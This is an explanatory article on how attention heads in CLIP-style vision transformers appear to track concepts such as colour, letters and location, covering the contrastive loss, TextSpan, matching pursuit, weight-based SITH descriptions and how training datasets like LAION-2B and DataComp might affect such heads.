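# Concept-tracking attention heads in contrastive image-text models and the effect of training data

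## Contrastive image-text models, attention heads and the question about data

A contrastive image-text model is a neural network that turns images and text into vectors (lists of numbers), so that an image and a caption that fits it get similar vectors. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. In the versions discussed here, the image encoder is a vision transformer, a stack of layers that each contain a dozen or more parallel units called attention heads.

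Some of these heads appear to track one kind of property each. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) found heads for colours, letters, shapes and geographic locations. They used TextSpan, an algorithm that picks the texts that explain most of the variance in a head's output. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) scored the heads of six released models and reported that models trained on larger and more diverse data tend to have more heads that match a single concept. That claim is hard to test because released models differ in many ways besides their training data.

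### How CLIP learns

CLIP learns from images paired with text that accompanied them on the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the training task, which is to match each caption in a batch to its image. Each training step uses a batch of N pairs. An image encoder produces a vector for each image, and a text encoder produces one for each caption. A linear map takes each vector into a shared space, where it is rescaled to length 1. The dot product of an image vector and a caption vector is then their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the vectors point in similar directions. These similarities form an N × N table, with the N true pairs on the diagonal and the N² − N mismatches elsewhere. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the mismatches.

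The quantity that training minimises is the contrastive loss. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image i and caption j, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image i, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption i. The temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity. CLIP learns τ along with its weights, starting from 0.07.

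A batch of three shows the arithmetic. Suppose it holds photographs of a red apple, a green apple and a red bus, with these similarities:

| | "a red apple" | "a green apple" | "a red bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the red apple | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Photo of the green apple | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Photo of the red bus | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

With τ = 0.1, the first row becomes 3, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the right caption gets 20.1 / 30.2, or 0.67 of the probability. The second and third rows give 0.60 and 0.84. The right image gets 0.57, 0.71 and 0.84 down the columns. The average of the six negative logarithms is 0.36, compared with ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for a model that assigns equal probabilities. Most of the remaining loss comes from confusion between the two apples, which differ only in colour, while the red apple and the red bus differ in kind of object.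 A model can therefore lower its loss by representing both colour and kind, but the formula doesn't require it to keep them in separate heads.

Real batches are far larger. Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs per batch, so the model had to pick out each image's caption from among 32,767 wrong ones. They went through the whole training set 32 times.

After training, the model can use the same comparison to classify images. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the model picks the caption most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the test dataset. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the usual measure of how good a CLIP model is.

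### The vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, already the standard network for text, to images with few changes. This vision transformer cuts an image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 patches if they are 14 pixels wide and 49 if they are 32 pixels wide. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, or token, and the model adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The sequence also includes a class token, which corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every image. It collects information from the patches layer by layer, and its final state represents the whole image.

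Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which then processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The paper covers small language models, but the same algebra applies to image models.

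The attention block is itself a sum over heads, which work side by side without exchanging anything within the layer. For the class token, a head does the following:

1. It compares the class token with every token in the image and turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1.
2. It multiplies every token's vector by a fixed matrix, the value-output matrix.
3. It averages the results, using the attention weights, and adds the average to the class token's residual stream.

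Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's two steps are separable. The attention weights determine where information comes from, and the value-output matrix determines what kind of information moves. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image patch that shows an apple. Attention routes information from that patch to the class token, and the value-output matrix might pass on the apple's redness. A head could therefore specialise in where it attends, in what it passes on, or in both.

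Vision transformers come in standard sizes. The Base model has 12 layers of 12 heads (144 in total), Large has 24 layers of 16 (384), and Huge has 32 layers of 16 (512). ViT-L/14 is the Large model with 14-pixel patches. Smaller patches leave the number of heads unchanged but produce more tokens, which require more computation. A label such as L22.H8 means head 8 of layer 22, with both numbered from zero.

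### The image vector as a sum

Because every component only adds to the residual stream, the final image vector splits into separate terms. Let P be the linear map from the class token into the space that images share with text. Then, in the decomposition by Gandelsman and colleagues,

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P z^{0} + \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h}(I) + \sum_{l} m_{l}(I), \qquad c_{l,h}(I) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, P\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

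Here $z^0$ is the initial class token, $m_l$ is the MLP term from layer l, and $c_{l,h}$ is the direct contribution of head h in layer l. To produce this contribution, the head multiplies the incoming tokens $z_i$ by the value-output matrix and the attention weights α, and P then maps the result into the shared space.

One complication is that CLIP applies layer normalisation, which recentres and rescales vectors, to the class token just before P. The scale depends on the whole vector, so in principle no term is independent of the others. To handle this, Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and scale for each image as the model processes it, fold the scale into P and divide the leftover constant equally among the attention terms. The sum is then exact for that image.

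Every direct contribution is a vector in the space where CLIP compares images with captions. Because the dot product distributes over a sum, the dot product of an image vector with the vector for "a photo with the letter K" is the sum of many dot products, one for each head and each other component. A researcher can record a single head's contribution for thousands of images and check which texts its variation aligns with. An image model trained only on class labels has no text encoder to supply vectors for this comparison.

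The comparison has weak points. The contrastive loss applies only to whole image vectors, so training does not push an individual head's contribution towards the vector of any caption. Any resemblance between the two is an empirical finding about the model. Image vectors and text vectors are also known to occupy separate regions of the shared space, and Gentile and colleagues correct for this gap before they match anything to words. Direct contributions also leave out indirect effects. The tokens $z_i$ that reach a late head already contain what earlier heads wrote, so an early head can matter a good deal even if its own term in the sum is small.

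The late attention layers account for most of the sum's effect. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all MLPs with their averages over ImageNet, and the zero-shot accuracy of a ViT-L/14 fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Averaging out the attention layers also had little effect until they reached the last four, where accuracy dropped steeply. Most work on concept-tracking heads therefore covers only those four layers, which contain 48 heads in a Base model and 64 in a Large one. This is sensible for studying direct effects, but it leaves most heads unexamined.

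### The training sets

Three families of training data recur in this research. The first is WebImageText, OpenAI's own set of 400 million image-text pairs, which the company has not published. To cover a broad range of subjects, Radford and colleagues drew up 500,000 search queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and adding common word pairs, article titles and entries from the dictionary database WordNet. They then gathered pairs whose text included one of the queries, taking at most 20,000 per query, which keeps very common subjects from crowding out the rest. The average is 800 pairs per query.

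LAION-2B, by contrast, is public. It contains 2.32 billion image-text pairs and is the English part of a larger collection that Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B*. They took images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and paired them with the alternative text that web authors supply for readers who cannot see the picture. They then scored every pair with OpenAI's smaller CLIP model, a ViT-B/32, and discarded English pairs with a similarity below 0.28. Across all languages, filtering by similarity removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. They did not cap the number of pairs per subject. A smaller release, LAION-400M, matches the OpenAI set in size.

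The third family comes from DataComp, a benchmark in which participants choose the training data and the training code stays fixed. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) assembled a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, removed unsafe content and near-copies of test images, and drew random subsets of 1.28 billion, 128 million and 12.8 million pairs. They trained a model of a set size for each pool. Their best filter for the largest pool keeps a pair only if its CLIP similarity is in the top 30% and its image resembles something in ImageNet. The resulting dataset, DataComp-1B, has 1.4 billion pairs. Released models with "DataComp" in their names can therefore differ by a factor of a thousand in the amount of data used to train them.

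These sets are less independent than they look because OpenAI's models filtered both LAION-2B and DataComp-1B. Whatever those models matched badly to text is likely to be scarce in the newer sets as well. The choice of filter also seems to matter more than the choice of crawl. When Gadre and colleagues applied LAION's filter to their own pool, they got 55.3% on ImageNet, compared with 55.7% for the same number of pairs from LAION-2B.

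### Unique pairs, samples seen, compute and diversity

"More data" can mean more unique pairs, which are the different image-text pairs in the training set, or more samples seen, which are the pairs processed during training, including repeats. OpenAI trained on 400 million unique pairs for 32 passes, which makes about 13 billion samples seen. In an example from Gadre and colleagues, a training run of 12.8 billion samples makes two passes over a set of 6.4 billion pairs or four passes over a set of 3.2 billion.

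Compute is the total arithmetic done in training, which they count in multiply-accumulate operations. It depends on the number of samples seen, including repeats, and the number of operations per sample. Their figures imply roughly 7 billion operations per sample for a ViT-B/32, 20 billion for a ViT-B/16 and 86 billion for a ViT-L/14. The table uses their numbers, and the passes are calculated from them.

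| Training set | Unique pairs | Samples seen | Passes | Model | Compute | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.4 billion | 13 billion | 32 | ViT-L/14 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 75.5% |
| LAION-400M | 0.4 billion | 13 billion | 32 | ViT-L/14 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 13 billion | 6 | ViT-L/14 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 73.1% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 13 billion | 9 | ViT-L/14 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 79.2% |
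| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 34 billion | 15 | ViT-H/14 | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 78.0% |

The larger of the two LAION sets has nearly six times as many unique pairs as the smaller, but training on it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points at equal compute. DataComp-1B has fewer pairs than LAION-2B, yet training on it gave 6.1 points higher accuracy. At this scale, the choice of pairs affected accuracy far more than the number of pairs.

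The value of extra pairs also depends on how long training lasts. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) separately varied model size, dataset size and the number of samples seen during training. At 3 or 13 billion samples seen, their Base models did not improve when the dataset grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, and sometimes got worse. At 34 billion, the larger dataset was clearly better. A ViT-L/14 trained on 400 million pairs hardly improved when the number of samples seen rose from 13 to 34 billion. These results concern the accuracy of whole models, and the number of concept-tracking heads may not follow the same pattern.

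Diversity is the vaguest of these terms. Madasu and colleagues call LAION-2B larger and more diverse but give no measure of diversity. One could count the distinct subjects in the captions, using a list like OpenAI's query list, and check how evenly the pairs are spread over them. One could also group the images by visual similarity, as Gadre and colleagues did when they sorted theirs into 100,000 groups as a step in filtering. If $p_k$ is the share of images in group k, then $\exp(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k)$ gives an effective number of groups, which ranges from 1 when a single group holds every image to 100,000 when all groups are the same size. The result would depend on the model used to sort the images, which in their case was again OpenAI's CLIP.

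By a measure like this, a large set could easily be less diverse than a small one. LAION-2B has almost six times as many pairs as OpenAI's set, but only OpenAI's set limits the number of pairs on common subjects. The filter used to build DataComp-1B drops images unlike those in ImageNet, which probably narrows the range of subjects, but accuracy rose from 72.3% with the unfiltered pool to 79.2% with the filtered set.

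### The questions about heads and data

Do attention heads in contrastive image-text models track concepts? Does the training data change how many of them do? If two models differ in the number of such heads, could the cause be compute, model size, architecture or training objective rather than the data?

The third question is the hardest to settle with models that others have already trained. The obvious comparison is between OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and one trained on LAION-2B, which match in size and architecture but differ in the number of unique pairs, how the pairs were collected and how they were filtered. Compute may differ too, because the LAION-2B model that Gandelsman and colleagues examined reaches 75.25% on ImageNet, above the 73.1% in the table, which suggests that it processed more than 13 billion samples in training. Batch size also differs, since Cherti and colleagues used up to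 88,000 pairs at a time, although they found that this changed accuracy by half a point at most.

Random subsets allow a cleaner test. Gadre and colleagues drew random subsets of between 1% and 75% of a pool and trained on each for the same number of samples, counting repeats. This changes the number of unique pairs while keeping the kind of data and the compute constant. They measured accuracy, which was much lower for small subsets. The same design would work for studying how the number of unique pairs affects attention heads.

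The training objective needs a separate comparison. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their vision transformers to predict class labels, of which the standard version of ImageNet has 1,000, while CLIP learns from free text that may mention colour, place or the letters on a sign. Heads that track these properties might depend more on training with captions than on the number of captions.

The answers also depend on what counts as a concept-tracking head, because three properties are easy to confuse. A head is specialised if its output varies mainly with one kind of feature across many images. It is aligned with a concept if what it responds to or outputs matches something a person can name. It is useful if the model does worse at some task without it.

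A head might be specialised without being aligned if it responds to a single visual regularity for which nobody has a word. It would look the same if the word existed but was missing from the description pool, the fixed list of texts that a method such as TextSpan chooses from. Gandelsman and colleagues mention such gaps in the pool as one reason why many heads seem to lack a clear role. Another is that some heads may have a coherent role only in combination with others. Conversely, the few texts that best describe a head may all name colours even though much of its output varies with something else. A head's usefulness also depends on the task. A head that responds to letters may help with street signs but not with photographs of pets, and removing it may have no effect if other heads carry the same information.

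## Describing heads from their outputs on images

A head's direct contribution to the image vector is a list of numbers (768 in a ViT-L/14) that changes with every image. TextSpan summarises thousands of these vectors in a short list of texts. Gandelsman and colleagues compare it to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. TextSpan can return only the directions of texts in the description pool, so each direction comes with a label, whereas most directions PCA could return have no name.

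### The algorithm

Let $c_k$ be the head's direct contribution for image k, out of K images, and let $\bar{c}$ be the average of these vectors. The variance that a set of texts $\mathcal{T}$ explains is

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}\,(c_k - \bar{c}) \right\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ projects a vector onto the space that the text vectors span. The aim is to find the m texts with the largest V. PCA has a formula for its best directions, but there is none for choosing from a fixed list, and a pool of 3,498 texts contains more than four quadrillion sets of five. TextSpan therefore chooses one text at a time:

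1. Run the model on a set of images, here from ImageNet, and record the head's direct contribution for each.
2. Encode every text in the pool with CLIP's text encoder and project it onto the span of the head's outputs. This discards any part of the text that the head has no way to express.
3. Take the dot product of each text with each output, and compute the variance of these numbers across the images.
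4. Add the text with the largest variance to the list.
5. Subtract from every output its component along the chosen text. Do the same to every text in the pool.
6. Go back to step 3 until the list has m texts.

Because step 3 uses variance, TextSpan describes only what changes in a head's output from one image to the next. If a head output the same large vector for every image, every text would score zero, even one that closely resembled the vector.

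Variance also ignores sign, so a high-scoring text identifies an axis, and some images lie at the opposite end from the text. When "Timeless black and white" ranks first for L21.H0, that head may respond to black-and-white photographs, to vivid colour, or to both in opposite directions.

### A worked example

Suppose a head's output has two dimensions, and four images produce the outputs (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which average to (0, 0). The pool holds three texts.

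| Text | Vector | Dot products with the four outputs | Variance, round 1 | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 2, −2, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| "crimson" | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6, −1.6, 0.6, −0.6 | 1.46 | 0.18 |
| "square" | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Step 2 changes nothing here because the outputs already span the whole plane. In round 1, "red" has the largest variance and goes on the list. Step 5 then turns the outputs into (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the texts into (0, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0, 1). In round 2, "square" has the largest variance, 0.50, and goes on the list. "Red" explains 2.0 of the outputs' total variance of 2.5, and "square" explains the remaining 0.5. "Crimson" came second in round 1 but isn't added to the list, because removing the "red" direction also removed most of the variance that "crimson" could explain.

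Subtracting "red" from the texts as well as from the outputs matters when TextSpan removes the next text. It doesn't change the dot products in round 2, because the remaining outputs are already at right angles to "red". But if the pool had no "square", "crimson" would come second, and removing its original direction (0.8, 0.6) from the output (0, 1) would leave (−0.48, 0.64). This puts some "red" back into an output that had none. Removing the trimmed direction (0, 0.6) would instead leave (0, 0).

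The algorithm does not restore the trimmed texts to their original length, and this affects the order of the list. "Red" and "crimson" together span the plane, so by the formula for V they explain 2.5, as much as "red" and "square". TextSpan picks "square" over "crimson" only because more of its vector remains after the subtraction. This is sensible for a description because it discourages near-synonyms, but the scores in step 3 are not gains in explained variance. Step 2 has a similar effect. If there were a third dimension that the head never used, a text at (0.6, 0, 0.8) would shrink to (0.6, 0), which points the same way as "red" but scores only 0.72.

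### TextSpan as matching pursuit

This procedure closely resembles matching pursuit, a signal-processing method that approximates a signal with a few items from a fixed dictionary. Matching pursuit picks the item that correlates best with the signal, subtracts it and repeats the process on what is left. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) relate TextSpan to simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit (SOMP), a variant that chooses one set of items for many signals at once. For an attention head, the signals are its outputs on different images, and the dictionary is the description pool.

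SOMP selects the text whose dot products have the largest sum of absolute values, while TextSpan selects the one whose dot products have the largest variance. Variance gives more weight to large deviations from the mean because it squares them. In the worked example, the absolute values add up to 4.0 for "red", 4.4 for "crimson" and 2.0 for "square". SOMP would therefore start with "crimson", which has a non-zero dot product with all four outputs, whereas "red" has one with only two. After SOMP removes "crimson", the sums are 2.4 for "red" and 3.2 for "square", so its list is "crimson, square", while TextSpan's is "red, square".

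Both lists explain all the variance, and most people would read either as a mixture of colour and shape. In this example, the selection rule affects the wording more than the meaning. But when the pool contains thousands of overlapping texts, the top text in a list is less reliable than a theme shared by several texts.

The link to matching pursuit has also led to further methods, including Head Pursuit, which uses SOMP to look for specialised attention heads. Maiorca (2026) describes it in a chapter of *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*. Head Pursuit extends the search from image encoders to models that generate text.

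### Where the texts come from

Gandelsman and colleagues generated their pool of texts with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They asked it for short, generic image characteristics, one at a time, and gave examples such as "Warm indoor scene". They then looked for patterns in the texts and asked ChatGPT for more examples of them, including more colours and letters. This brought the pool to 3,498 texts.

The second round of prompting makes a head's role easier to recognise, because a head that varies with colour can fill five places with colours only if the pool contains enough of them. But it also makes the number of heads with an obvious role depend partly on choices made while building the pool. Colours and letters got extra texts because ChatGPT's first answers already included some. If those answers missed a property altogether, nobody had a reason to ask for more texts about it.

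In the worked example, the head's description depends heavily on which texts are in the pool. Without "red", the description is "crimson, square". Without either colour word, it is "square", although that text explains only 0.5 of the total variance of 2.5, or 20%. TextSpan cannot return an empty list. It would produce five texts even for a head in an untrained network, because some text always has the largest variance.

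In the published lists, the first text for L20.H3 is "Intrica wood carvingte", a garbled phrase from the pool, and the rest mention Spain, Bora Bora, a preschool teacher and a breeze. The lists rank the texts but do not give the share of variance each one explains, so readers can't tell whether a head's first text captures most of its behaviour or is only the best of a poor selection.

### The choice of images

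The choice of images affects a head's description as much as the choice of texts. Suppose the head in the worked example stays the same, but the image set now has eight images for each of the outputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) and still one for each of the others. The variances become 0.44 for "red", 0.60 for "crimson" and 0.89 for "square". The head now looks like a shape head only because the new set contains more images that differ in shape.

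More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and "An image with dogs" is among the first five texts for at least four heads (L21.H2, L21.H4, L22.H4 and L22.H6). Only L22.H6 looks like an animal head, since its other texts are about wildlife, birds, a dragonfly and cats. For the others, the text may rank high partly because the image set contains so many dogs. Gentile and colleagues avoid this problem by describing heads from their weights, without any images.

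### The heads of ViT-L/14

Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to all 64 heads in the last four layers of a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. They then read the lists of texts and assigned roles to heads by hand. The table shows a selection, with each text shortened to the thing it names.

| Head | What the first five texts name | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| L21.H11 | Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus, Seoul | Geographic location |
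| L22.H2 | A park, a home, a subway station, a street, a lake | Type of setting |
| L21.H9 | Blue, purple, pink, orange, black and white | Colour |
| L22.H11 | Charcoal grey, sepia, white, black and white, red | Colour |
| L22.H8 | The letters V, F, D, T and X | Letters |
| L23.H10 | Six subjects, four people, the numbers 3, 10 and 15 | Counting |
| L22.H6 | Wildlife, birds, dogs, a dragonfly, cats | Animals |
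| L22.H1 | An arch, a triangle, an oval, a rectangle, a sphere | Shape |
| L22.H7 | Winter, spring, autumn, summer, a posed shot | Season |
| L20.H5 | Samoa, urban nostalgia, the letter K, the Colorado Rockies, a chance discovery | None clear |

Some of these lists are hard to attribute to chance. The pool has thousands of texts, yet the five ranked highest for one head are all letters of the alphabet. The lists for L21.H11 and L22.H1 are just as uniform.

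Other labels are imprecise. The texts for L23.H10 describe both the number of people or objects in a picture and written numbers, so the head might respond to quantity, digits or both, and the texts alone are not enough to tell which. The texts also don't show whether L22.H8 responds to particular letters or to any writing. The label "location" covers both where in the world a photograph was taken, as in L21.H11, and what kind of place it shows, as in L22.H2.

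Several heads often share a property. Colour dominates the lists of at least four heads. L21.H0 and L22.H11 lean towards black and white, sepia and muted tones, while L21.H9 and L22.H10 lean towards bright hues such as orange and pink. Geographic texts fill the lists of L21.H1 and L21.H11, and Gandelsman and colleagues also label L22.H13 as a geolocation head. More heads therefore do not necessarily mean more concepts, since a model could gain colour heads by splitting the same information among more of them.

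Many heads have no obvious role, especially in layer 20. The texts listed for L20.H4 are about numbers of people, and those for L20.H6 describe kinds of places, but most of the other lists in that layer mix different subjects. The list for L20.H2, for instance, mentions a police car, Laos, an alpine chalet, a small object and a desert sandstorm.

Place names appear among the first five texts of at least 12 of the 16 heads in layer 20. These heads may all carry some geographical information, or the pool may have so many place names, pointing in so many directions, that one of them usually lies close to the remaining variation. A control that runs TextSpan on random outputs of the same dimension and counts how often place names appear could separate these explanations.

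The catalogue also gives inconsistent locations for the texture head, with texts about pointillism, woven baskets and quilted fabric. The main text lists it as L23.H12, but the appendix lists the same five texts under L22.H0. This doesn't affect the finding that such a head exists, but anyone who wants to study or remove it would first need to check which index is right.

### Checking the descriptions against images

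Gandelsman and colleagues checked the labels in several ways. For a number of heads, they took the first text on the head's list and retrieved the images whose direct contributions had the largest dot product with it. The images fitted the texts. They repeated this with the first ten texts for each of three randomly chosen heads, and found that the first text matched its images in most cases. Choosing heads at random guards against showing only the best ones. But the test covers only the highest-scoring images for each text, and a head could behave differently on the thousands of other images.

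A second check uses only images. It measures the similarity of two images by the dot product of a head's contributions for them, so each head defines its own kind of similarity. For one example image, the nearest neighbours are pictures of black-and-white objects under a colour head and pictures with two objects under a counting head. Because this check does not depend on a pool of descriptions, it is better evidence that the heads are specialised. However, the results are illustrations, and nobody scored how often the neighbours share the expected property.

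The third check relies on a head's output also being a sum of contributions from image patches. The dot product of each patch's contribution with a text's embedding shows how much that patch adds to the output in the text's direction, which gives a map over the image. For L22.H13, the strongest text for one photograph is "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches responsible are those that show the Eiffel Tower. For "isosceles triangle", the patches responsible are those that contain triangles.

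These maps make a label more believable, because a head that produced "Paris" from the sky or the picture border would not be tracking location. They also make the label "location" more specific. In this photograph the head seems to rely on a landmark, so "landmarks" might describe part of its role as well as "geography" does.

### How much accuracy the texts preserve

The lists of five show only the first texts that TextSpan returns for each head. For a numerical test, Gandelsman and colleagues used up to 60 texts per head and replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto the span of those texts. They also replaced every MLP and every earlier attention layer with its average over ImageNet. With 60 texts per head, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Averaging the MLPs alone lowered accuracy to 74.12%, so the other two changes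 together lowered it by only another 1.35 points.

The reduction from 768 dimensions to 60 that Gandelsman and colleagues describe is less impressive than it sounds, because a head never uses all 768. A Large model has token vectors of 1,024 numbers and 16 heads per layer, so each head has a width of 64, and its value-output matrix can produce variation in only about 64 independent directions. Sixty well-spread vectors would cover nearly all of these directions, even if the vectors had nothing to do with words.

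The comparisons between pools are more informative. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the ChatGPT texts with 3,498 random vectors, and separately with the 3,498 most common English words. The ChatGPT texts gave higher accuracy for every list length from 10 to 60, so they fit the heads better than arbitrary directions do. ChatGPT also wrote a larger pool of 28,767 texts by listing 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class without naming the class. This pool gave even higher accuracy with short lists, but its advantage almost disappeared at 60 texts per head, as expected if 60 directions are enough for almost any pool.

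This test measures how well the texts span a head's output, not whether the head has a single role. A head with no theme could pass it with 60 unrelated texts. The accuracy of 72.77% is an average over all 64 heads, including those with no clear role, so it doesn't support any particular label.

### Comparing a head with its main direction

If a head tracks one property, its first principal component, the direction in which its output varies most, should get much the same description as its full output. Basile and colleagues compared the two descriptions for all 64 heads and expressed their agreement as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds a reference average.

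In the worked example, the first principal component is the horizontal axis. It accounts for 2.0 of the 2.5 total variance (80%), and "red" describes it perfectly. "Square" is also in the head's full description but does not contribute to that component, so the agreement is good but incomplete.

The Z-scores vary widely. The letters head, L22.H8, has a score of 4.93, so a single direction is enough to recover the role that TextSpan found in its full output. L20.H8 has a score of 0.02, which means that the description of its main direction agrees with that of the whole head no better than the reference average.

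L20.H8 is a reason to be careful about labelling heads from their lists of texts. Its Z-score suggests that the label "location head" would miss the largest part of what the head varies with, even though its five texts in the catalogue loosely fit that label. Three name places (Rioja, Borneo and the Icelandic glaciers), and the other two describe urban energy and a seaside scene.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because some properties need more than one direction. Colours differ in hue, brightness and saturation, and places differ in many ways, so a head could be devoted to either without having one dominant axis. Letters may be readable from a single direction because, for this property, ImageNet images differ mainly in whether they contain writing. The score is also limited by the pool of texts. If no text in the pool describes what a head responds to, both of the head's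 descriptions will be wrong, but they may still agree.

Basile and colleagues also used the principal components to adapt models to specific tasks. Their method, ResiDual, leaves the trained model in place but strengthens the components relevant to a task and weakens the rest. Across 70 combinations of seven models and ten datasets, they report accuracy on a level with fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's own weights through further training. This is good evidence that the components separate information that matters for a task from information that doesn't. The components need not match concepts that people can name, because ResiDual learns from the task itself how much weight to give each one.

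### The same heads on 14 datasets

Because the descriptions depend on ImageNet, a head's apparent role might not hold on other images. Basile and colleagues examined this by running the heads on 14 image datasets and comparing the subspaces that each head's outputs occupy, meaning the directions in which the outputs vary on each dataset. A head's main directions should stay roughly the same across datasets if it tracks the same property everywhere, but shift if its description reflects a peculiarity of ImageNet.

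They conclude that the principal components encode specialised roles across a wide range of image data. This result makes it less likely that the whole catalogue is a by-product of one set of photographs. It also strengthens the case for specialisation without relying on verbal descriptions, since one can compare two subspaces directly.

This comparison is limited because a dataset shows only the variation it contains. In the worked example, if every image produced (0, 1) or (0, −1), the horizontal axis would be hidden and the head would seem to occupy a different subspace, even though its weights were the same. Low similarity between two datasets can therefore come from the images or from the head's behaviour. High similarity is easier to interpret, but it shows only that the head writes in the same directions on both datasets, and the names for those directions still come from the description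 pool.

Basile and colleagues showed the 14 image datasets to models whose training had already finished. Their comparison therefore tests whether a head's role is stable when the input changes, not how training data affects that role. A head might keep its role on all 14 datasets because of the training objective, the architecture or some feature of the original captions. Basile and colleagues also compare models with different training objectives, which tests these possible causes more directly.

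The catalogue describes one ViT-L/14 at the end of one training run on LAION-2B, so it cannot show when the letters head appeared, whether a smaller set of captions would have produced it, or whether a second run on the same data would produce it. Answering these questions requires describing other models in the same way and comparing the results.

Researchers cannot compare heads across models by number. As Maiorca explains, networks that learn the same task on related data can still end up with incompatible internal coordinates, because their random starting points and training differ. Even if head 8 of layer 22 tracks letters in one ViT-L/14, the same head in another may have nothing to do with letters. Researchers have to match or count heads by their descriptions instead, so the choice of images and texts used to describe the heads affects every comparison.

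The pool of texts could even favour one model over another. It has extra texts for some properties, such as colours and letters, and may have few or none for others. If one model's heads track well-covered properties and another's track poorly covered ones, the first model will appear to have more concept-tracking heads even if the true numbers are equal. Researchers could check for this by building several pools from different prompts and seeing whether the ranking of the models changes.

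## Describing heads from their weights

TextSpan's description of a head can change with the images used. To avoid this, Gentile and colleagues use the head's weights, which stay fixed after training. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), splits each head into up to 64 directions and attaches a few texts to each, whereas TextSpan produces one list for the whole head.

### Reading and writing directions

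The value-output matrix, which determines what a head passes on, is the product of two smaller matrices. In a ViT-L/14, the value matrix compresses each token to 64 numbers and the output matrix expands the result back to 1,024, which limits the head to 64 independent directions.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites this matrix as a sum of simple steps. For an incoming token z, in the notation used earlier,

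$$W_{VO}\,z = \sum_{j=1}^{64} \sigma_j\,(u_j^\top z)\,v_j$$

Each $u_j$ is a reading direction and each $v_j$ is a writing direction, both of length 1. The head measures how much of $u_j$ the token contains, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_j$, and writes that amount of $v_j$. The reading directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the writing directions. The terms run from the largest singular value to the smallest, and the first few give the best possible approximation of the matrix with that many terms.

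A direction with a large singular value can still contribute little to a head's output. Suppose $\sigma_1$ is 4 and $\sigma_2$ is 1. If a typical token contains 0.1 of $u_1$ and 1.0 of $u_2$, the head writes 0.4 of $v_1$ and 1.0 of $v_2$, so the second direction matters more. Gentile and colleagues note that the actual contribution also depends on the input tokens and the attention weights. The head's weights therefore show what it can write, but finding out what it usually writes requires running the model on images.

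The singular value decomposition also doesn't fully determine the directions. Reversing the signs of both $u_j$ and $v_j$ gives the same matrix, so the choice of which end of the axis to label is arbitrary. If two singular values are equal, rotating their directions within the plane they span also leaves the matrix unchanged, provided the reading and writing directions rotate together. When singular values are close, the split between a "red" direction and a "purple" one may therefore mean little, and a theme shared by several directions is better evidence than any single label.

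### How COMP chooses texts

To compare a writing direction with texts, Gentile and colleagues first map the direction into the space that images and captions share. They then subtract the average image vector from the direction and the average text vector from each text's vector, which compensates for the gap between image and text vectors.

SITH therefore still uses some data. The image average comes from CC12M, a public set of about 12 million image-text pairs, and the text average comes from the description pool. The correction is easier to justify for image vectors than for singular vectors, which don't represent images. It shifts every singular vector by the same amount, so a different image average could change every description a little.

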